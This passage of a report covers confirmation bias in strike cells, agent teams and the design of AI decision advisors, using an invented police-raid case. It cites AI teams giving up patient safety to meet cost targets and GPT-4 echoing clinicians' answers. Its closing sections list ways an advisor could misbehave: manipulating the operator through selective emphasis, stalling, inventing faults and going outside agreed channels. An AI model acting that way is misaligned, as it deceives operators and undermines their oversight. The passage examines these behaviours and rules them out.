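The Pentagon's reforms drew on several of these ideas. After reviewing the Kabul strike, Said, the Air Force inspector general, recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike cells, better information sharing among everyone supporting a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians before launching. To counter the bias, he suggested having someone in the cell question the identification, a role similar to a red team.

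The second proposal has the clearest link to what went wrong, since the CIA's warning about children reached the people who needed it too late. But the proposal could also spread a wrong label, as Maven's shared picture can. To limit that risk, a screener could write down what they see before joining the common channel, as in sequential unmasking.

The red team would be an assigned dissenter, with all the weaknesses Nemeth found. A dissenter in a strike cell could still be more useful than the experiments suggest if their job were to look for particular things, such as children in the courtyard, instead of arguing a case. They would also need the power to delay a launch, or at least to make the commander respond to their objection before launching.

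In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a much broader programme, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It called for measures to reduce misidentification, including misidentification caused by confirmation bias, and for staff who would tell commanders about civilian life around a target. It also created a centre to collect lessons and train people. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon began cutting the programme's staff in 2025, the year before the Minab strike.

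The cuts removed people who could have examined old entries in Iran once war became likely. Because their job was to study a target's civilian surroundings, they would have had a reason to search for a school, which few others in the pipeline seem to have had. But a full staff might also have missed the false entry before the strike, since the entry had survived the years when the plan was in force.

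Nobody published a trial of the plan, and actual strikes would be a poor way to test it. If 2 percent of strikes hit a misidentified target and the reforms halved that rate, researchers would need reliable findings on about 2,300 strikes before the reforms and 2,300 after to have a good chance of detecting the change. The military could learn more quickly from exercises with recorded footage in which the instructors know what each vehicle was carrying. It could randomly assign red teams to some strike cells and not others, then count the false targets each group attacks and the real ones it lets go.

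### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Developers who build teams of AI agents to share a task are now adopting the same remedies. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

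Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but catching that many cases among the test patients would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

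Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap in any of the six versions the researchers tested. They tried dedicated reviewers, mutual review and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Putting one agent in charge of safety worked much better. This safety lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any part of the program. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

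Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, whether any noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. The table compares each arrangement with the ordinary team, averaged across models. If those three behaviours explain a gain, the gain should shrink when the analysis accounts for them.

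| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears once the analysis accounts for the three behaviours, which suggests that the lead helped by getting someone to test the whole program and repair it. The document hardly affected those behaviours and seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part.

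This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The model that read the transcripts knew how many sepsis cases each program had missed, so hindsight could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In a second task, a news recommender, the teams again did worse on safety, but the three behaviours explained the gap less clearly. All the agents were Claude models. The experiments measured how agents traded safety against another goal and did not test whether a team becomes too sure of a false hypothesis.

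Still, review failed in a similar way at Minab, where the false entry survived several reviews. A reviewer who checks only whether each stage did its job can approve every stage of a mistaken strike. The safety lead was responsible for the final result and had the authority to change it, whereas the head of Israel's devil's-advocate unit could only write papers and speak at meetings.

One lead, either an officer or an AI agent, could be responsible for a target's identification from the first report to the strike, with the power to send the target back. The lead would need to trace each item of evidence to its source and be free of any quota for approved targets. But relying on one lead also concentrates the risk of error. If everyone else checks less because the lead is responsible, no effective check remains when the lead believes the working hypothesis. An AI lead that runs on the same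 model as the other agents is also likely to share many of their errors.

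## What an AI advisor should do as the operator commits

Unlike a safety lead, who can send a target back, an AI advisor can only inform the operator who decides. Its advice has to change as the operator commits, because an operator who has no view yet can consider a list of possibilities but may have time to read only one sentence when about to give an order.

The relevant trials tested single steps, mostly with doctors or paid volunteers judging written cases. None tested the whole sequence or involved a strike.

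| Phase | What the advisor does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before a view forms | Offers several hypotheses | Trials with doctors, mostly favourable |
| | Has the operator record an estimate before seeing the advisor's | Trials with mixed results |
| As the view hardens | Traces each item to its origin and date, and counts independent sources | Inferred from past failures |
| | Searches without being told the favoured answer | Measured in AI models, but not in operators' decisions |
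| | Keeps its own estimate until new evidence arrives | Inferred |
| Near the action threshold | Gives one specific warning, with a check and the time it takes | One trial of a related cue, otherwise inferred |
| | Uses an agreed route to a second person | Inferred |

An invented police case shows how the steps fit together. A surveillance unit is watching a lock-up garage that a man visits late at night, and the operator must decide whether to send in an armed team. The unit has found weapons in one in ten of the garages it has watched. A wrongful raid does nine times as much harm as wrongly waiting, so the action threshold is 90 percent.

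### Before the operator has a view

Doctors usually think of one or a few diagnoses within seconds, and these guide what they ask next. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether suggestions help more before or after doctors start pursuing their own ideas. Each of 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group read the patient's complaint and then saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the other diagnoses their questions had not ruled out, and could change their answer. A third group had no list.

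Doctors with the early list got 69 percent of the diagnoses right, compared with 65 percent for the late list and 63 percent for no list. The early list's advantage over no list is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 1.31, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), but the late list's advantage may well be. The trial doesn't establish that an early list works better than a late one, because their confidence intervals overlap. The cases also suited the method, because the list always included the right diagnosis and a more common disease could always explain some of the symptoms.

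Two later trials also favoured early suggestions. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* was a replication in Greece. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* used actors as patients, and its 34 doctors were right 58 percent of the time with the tool and 50 percent without it, according to Pulse Today.

It is less clear why the lists help. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, looked for the reason in three experiments and found no consistent effect on doctors' certainty, the questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers. The researchers suspected that doctors were using the list to confirm what they already thought, so in the last experiment they removed the most likely diagnosis from it. Doctors then changed their minds 19 percent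 of the time, compared with 9 percent when the list included that diagnosis and 18 percent when there was no list.

Seeing one's own answer on a list may therefore be reassuring, although the two groups compared were recruited separately. The list may have had so little effect because doctors in these experiments, unlike those in the 2014 trial, had written down a diagnosis before they saw it. This suggests that an advisor should offer the hypotheses first and then ask how likely each one is, instead of asking for a favourite and then offering alternatives.

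The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it at the top of a ranked list of five gave the same wrong diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw a single answer and 30 percent for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, while the ranked list made no significant difference.

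These figures probably exaggerate how badly lists mislead people. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the groups did not see the same wrong answers, and with only 20 cases there were few wrong answers to compare. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake unaided. But the list in this study ranked the diagnoses and argued for the first one, whereas Kostopoulou and colleagues presented their early lists in random order, as things to look into. That difference could matter, and an unranked list seems the safer choice for an advisor.

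An interface can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, through features called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked.

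When the AI was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion and explanation picked its wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the forcing designs. People using the forcing designs still did worse in those cases than people with no AI, finding the right ingredient 27 percent of the time rather than 49 percent. People who simply saw the suggestion found it 8 percent of the time. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all cases. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most against wrong advice, so an agency that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

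In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge mock criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgment. Public agencies often show the advice first. In Catalonia, officials see a program's estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

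A trial with doctors found no such advantage in judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint work. Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's assessment and revising their answers. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

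The two sets of results are compatible if the best order depends on how often the AI is wrong. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent in this trial, so clinicians who relied on it usually gained. Agudo and colleagues studied cases in which the advice was wrong. An operator can't tell in advance whether the advice is wrong. Recording an estimate first may reduce accuracy a little when the advisor is right but give some protection when it is wrong. Even that protection is uncertain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

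A recorded estimate has a second use, which does not depend on those trials. The advisor can later start from the operator's own figure and work out how the evidence should have changed it.

The form should also let the operator answer "I don't know yet", which is often the right answer on the first evening of surveillance. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people working alone answered "don't know" 17 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the study. Giving people the option of asking an AI almost eliminated such answers.

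In the police case, the advisor lists weapons, stolen goods, lawful storage and "something else" in random order, along with an observation that would help tell them apart. The operator estimates a 15 percent chance of weapons. The advisor gets 10 percent from the unit's record and shows this figure only after the operator has entered theirs.

### As the view hardens

A week later, the file contains three reports of guns in the garage and a face-recognition match between the visitor and a man once convicted of selling weapons. The operator is now almost certain.

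The advisor traces each item to its origin and finds that an informant gave the first report on 3 March. The second is a partner agency's version of the same tip, and the third is a summary of the first two. The tip has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the face match, which relies on a nine-year-old photograph, has a ratio of 2. With these two independent sources, the probability of weapons is 47 percent. An operator who starts at 15 percent and counts the tip three times reaches 96 percent.

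The advisor can now say, "From your own starting estimate, the tip and the match support 59 percent. You reach 96 only if the three reports have separate sources." The operator can check this by opening three documents, without having to trust the advisor's view of what is in the garage.

None of the trials discussed here measured whether such tracing improves decisions. The case for it comes from failures like the reporting on Iraq, in which analysts counted one man's account many times. Software can also do the tracing quickly if the records identify each item's source.

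The advisor should handle the face match separately because the operator can judge it by eye. In experiments described in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people decided whether faces matched with help from an AI, and they did much worse when the AI was wrong. The advisor could show the operator the two photographs, mixed with a few other pairs, before revealing which pair the software had matched.

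Next, the advisor should run a search that does not start from the assumption of weapons. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched a clinician's diagnoses much more often after seeing them. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it went first, and 48 percent when it had the clinician's answers, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

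Sycophancy and the ordinary influence of earlier text may each account for some of that overlap. The remedy for both is to have software start a fresh copy of the model and give it the dated observations without the operator's messages or the file's conclusions. In the police case, the question would be "Who uses this garage, and for what?"

The operator tells the advisor, "I've done this for twenty years, and I'm sure." The advisor asks what the operator has seen that is not in the file. If the operator has nothing to add, the estimate stays at 47 percent, because the advisor has already counted the items behind the operator's certainty. If the operator then mentions seeing long, hard cases, which weapons dealers carry somewhat more often than other tenants (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), the estimate rises to 57 percent. Ignoring the cases would be as serious a design flaw as giving way to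 the operator's insistence.

The new search finds that the tenant rents out wedding lighting and the late visits match the dates of his bookings. Suppose searches find a business that fits the visits for 40 percent of tenants without weapons and 10 percent of those with weapons, who may want a cover. The probability of weapons then falls to 25 percent. The operator regards the business as a cover and keeps the estimate at 97 percent.

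| Point in the case | Operator's estimate | Advisor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First evening | 15% | 10% |
| Three reports and a face match | 96% | 47% |
| Operator insists, with nothing new | 96% | 47% |
| Long, hard cases | 97% | 57% |
| Wedding-lighting business | 97% | 25% |

How the advisor presents this disagreement may affect whether the operator takes it in. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", in which software stops recommending answers and instead helps people examine hypotheses of their choice by giving the evidence for and against each.

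Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In two experiments reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who received evidence about the hypotheses made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, though they also slightly underused good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in an experiment where people saw the evidence only if they requested it, and made little use of it.

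That last detail suggests a fix, though the studies also differed in other ways. An advisor could show the strongest item for weapons and the strongest item against them on the same screen, without being asked. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a similar test in which clinicians see arguments for two competing diagnoses and choose between them, but it has no results yet.

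Any of these formats could still fail if the operator accepts only part of what it shows. The operator who treats the wedding business as a cover, for example, has seen both columns and dismissed one.

### When the operator is about to act

A van backs up to the garage, and the operator, taking the weapons for granted, asks the advisor to draft the order for the raid. The advisor has doubts about the informant, the age of the photograph and the tenant's business, but if it lists them all, the operator will probably read none. It should raise the one that a quick check could settle.

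In this case, a neighbour's camera that points into the garage recorded the man opening his cases. The warning could read, "The cases may hold wedding lights. The neighbour's camera recorded them open last night. An officer can fetch the recording in eight minutes."

Suppose the recording will settle the question and there is a 10 percent chance that the van leaves in those eight minutes. By the advisor's estimate of 25 percent, the expected harm is 6.75 for raiding now and 0.025 for fetching the recording first. By the operator's estimate of 97 percent, the figures are 0.27 and about 0.10. Checking first is better by both estimates, and only someone more than 98.9 percent sure should raid without checking. The advisor therefore does not need to persuade the operator about what is in the garage.

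Some indirect evidence supports having the advisor name an easy check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Pointing the operator to a specific recording and time gives them a small, definite task, while a warning like "This identification may be unreliable" leaves them with all the work.

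The closest test of a warning about a particular case is a trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

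The result is encouraging, but the trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for most of the effect. The rating was also an average from three other language models, which may detect a planted error more easily than a natural mistake that they share. A green light on a shared mistake would make matters worse. For the garage, the recording is a better cue than another model's rating because it doesn't depend on how anyone trained a model.

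If the operator reads the warning and still wants to go ahead at once, the advisor alerts a second person. The unit has to set this up in advance. It might agree that the advisor will message a duty inspector at another station whenever the operator's estimate is above the threshold, the advisor's is below it, and an available check has not been done. The operator sees the same message at the same time.

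The inspector should first receive the dated items without either estimate, as in blind verification. The inspector, not the advisor, has the authority to hold the raid for fifteen minutes. This step is an inference from cases such as Kabul, where people outside the strike cell saw children on the video but had no quick way to reach the cell. An inspector who has been in the same room all day, or who has never overruled a colleague, would add little.

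### Warnings that people still read

Operators soon ignore an advisor that objects to everything. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) estimates that if a university used GPT-4o to decide which of its 10,000 students an adviser should contact, the model would recommend about 4,360 unnecessary contacts in one of its monthly rounds. The paper argues that students would learn to ignore the messages, including the ones that mattered. It did not measure this effect, but the number of unnecessary contacts makes it plausible.

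An advisor can prevent more mistakes by warning less often, even if it misses some. Suppose the police unit plans 200 raids a year, of which 20 would be wrongful. A sensitive advisor warns about 120 raids, including 18 of the wrongful ones. Because 85 percent of its warnings are false alarms, operators follow up only 30 percent of them and stop about five wrongful raids. A stricter advisor warns about 30 raids, including 14 wrongful ones. If operators follow up 80 percent of those warnings, they stop about 11 wrongful raids.

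It is a guess that people's attention would rise that much, and a unit would have to measure it. The unit could count how many warnings lead to a check and how many checks change the decision. If operators fetch the recording every time and it never changes their decision, the advisor is warning too often or about the wrong things.

Software can also present information without interrupting anyone. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed 24 changes of this kind in hospitals, such as new default options or more visible test results, and 19 of them improved care. Most of the changes concerned routine orders for drugs or tests, where a default can improve care even if the doctor doesn't think about it, but a raid has no safe default that software can fill in.

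Such prompts can work in a pilot and later fail. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines a trial of six prompts meant to improve prescribing for older people with diabetes. A pilot in two clinics had raised adherence to the guideline by about 5 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect. The advisor could show source counts and dates beside each item throughout the week without alerting the operator, so that the one interruption still stands out.

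### When time is short or the advisor is wrong

People can die if a check takes longer than the danger allows. Suppose the operator is instead watching a man in a crowded station who seems to be reaching for a gun. Wrongly waiting now does as much harm as wrongly using force, and each counts as 9. There is a 70 percent chance that the man has a gun and, if he does, a 50 percent chance that he will fire before anyone can check. The expected harm is 2.7 from acting at once and 3.15 from checking first, so the advisor should give its estimate without suggesting a check.

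The protocol therefore needs a time limit as well as a threshold. An advisor should compare how long a check would take with the time available before recommending it, rather than adding delay by default. People should also do as much checking as they can before the urgent moment. The unit could have asked the neighbours about cameras before the van arrived, and a good advisor would have suggested it when the two estimates first diverged.

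The more worrying objection is that the advisor may be confidently wrong. In nine of ten studies covered by the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians performed worse when an AI gave them incorrect advice. Experience helps only partly. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists.

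The early correct suggestions were there to build trust. An advisor whose warnings have been right for six months has built the same trust, so a wrong warning from it could stop a justified raid. This is a good reason for the advisor to ask for a check instead of telling the operator what to do. If the garage does hold rifles, obeying "Do not raid" will let them go, but fetching the recording will reveal them, with only a 10 percent risk that the van leaves first.

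In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a second opinion from the AI improved clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The AI helped on average, but the 12 cases show why the operator's first estimate should stay on the screen. An operator who has been talked out of a right answer can then see that they switched and look at what changed.

An advisor built to resist operators could also become biased. If it argues against every raid, its objections carry no information, like those of an appointed devil's advocate, so it has to be able to agree. If the recording shows rifles, the advisor should raise its estimate close to 100 percent and draft the order without searching for another objection. By the same rules, if an operator keeps waiting after the evidence has passed the threshold, the advisor should warn that waiting is now more dangerous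 than acting.

The unit can test for such a bias by recording both estimates for every case. If weapons turn up in about 25 of every 100 garages that the advisor put at 25 percent, its estimates are sound. If they turn up in 50, the advisor has been discouraging justified raids. The unit would also need to learn what was in at least a sample of the garages it never raided. Otherwise, it would be judging the advisor only on cases in which the operator overruled it.

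### Where the advisor's authority ends

An advisor that chooses what an operator sees can steer the decision without saying anything false. It could show the wedding bookings and leave out the long cases. That would be manipulation even if the raid were a mistake, because the operator would believe they had seen a fair selection. It would also be hard to detect, as it is when a chatbot reports only the true facts that suit its user.

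The unit can catch much of this by running the advisor twice on the same file, once with an operator who favours a raid and once with one who opposes it. The advisor may answer different questions in each run, but it should show the same main evidence and give the same estimate. When it gives a short warning, it should also say what it left out and where to find it. Every choice of order, colour or timing influences people to some extent, so the operators should know why the hypotheses come first, why the advisor's estimate is hidden and what triggers a message to the inspector. The protocol should exclude any nudge that stops working once people know about it.

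Some developers have published rules that make a similar distinction for their general models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a model to disagree openly and to decline to take part, but not to deceive the people it works for or sabotage their work. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways a model could wrongly steer a user. A police or military version may run under other instructions, so an agency can't assume that these rules apply to the advisor it has bought.

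In the garage case, such rules still let the advisor say that it disagrees, give its reasons, contact the inspector by the agreed route and record its objection. If its rules allow it to refuse to draft the order and it does refuse, it must say so at once so that a person can write the order instead. It may not deliberately work slowly, invent a fault in the radio link, soften the wording of the order or contact anyone outside the agreed route.

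These limits will sometimes have a terrible result. The operator may read the warning, the inspector may let the raid go ahead, and the team may break in on a man loading lamps. An advisor able to block the raid would have prevented that. But the same power would let a mistaken advisor block a raid on a garage full of rifles, and the people in charge could not tell beforehand whether the advisor was right. They could also never be sure whether a delay was a real fault or the advisor's doing, or whether a missing document really did not exist. Once operators suspect the advisor of interfering, they have good reason to disregard its honest warnings too.
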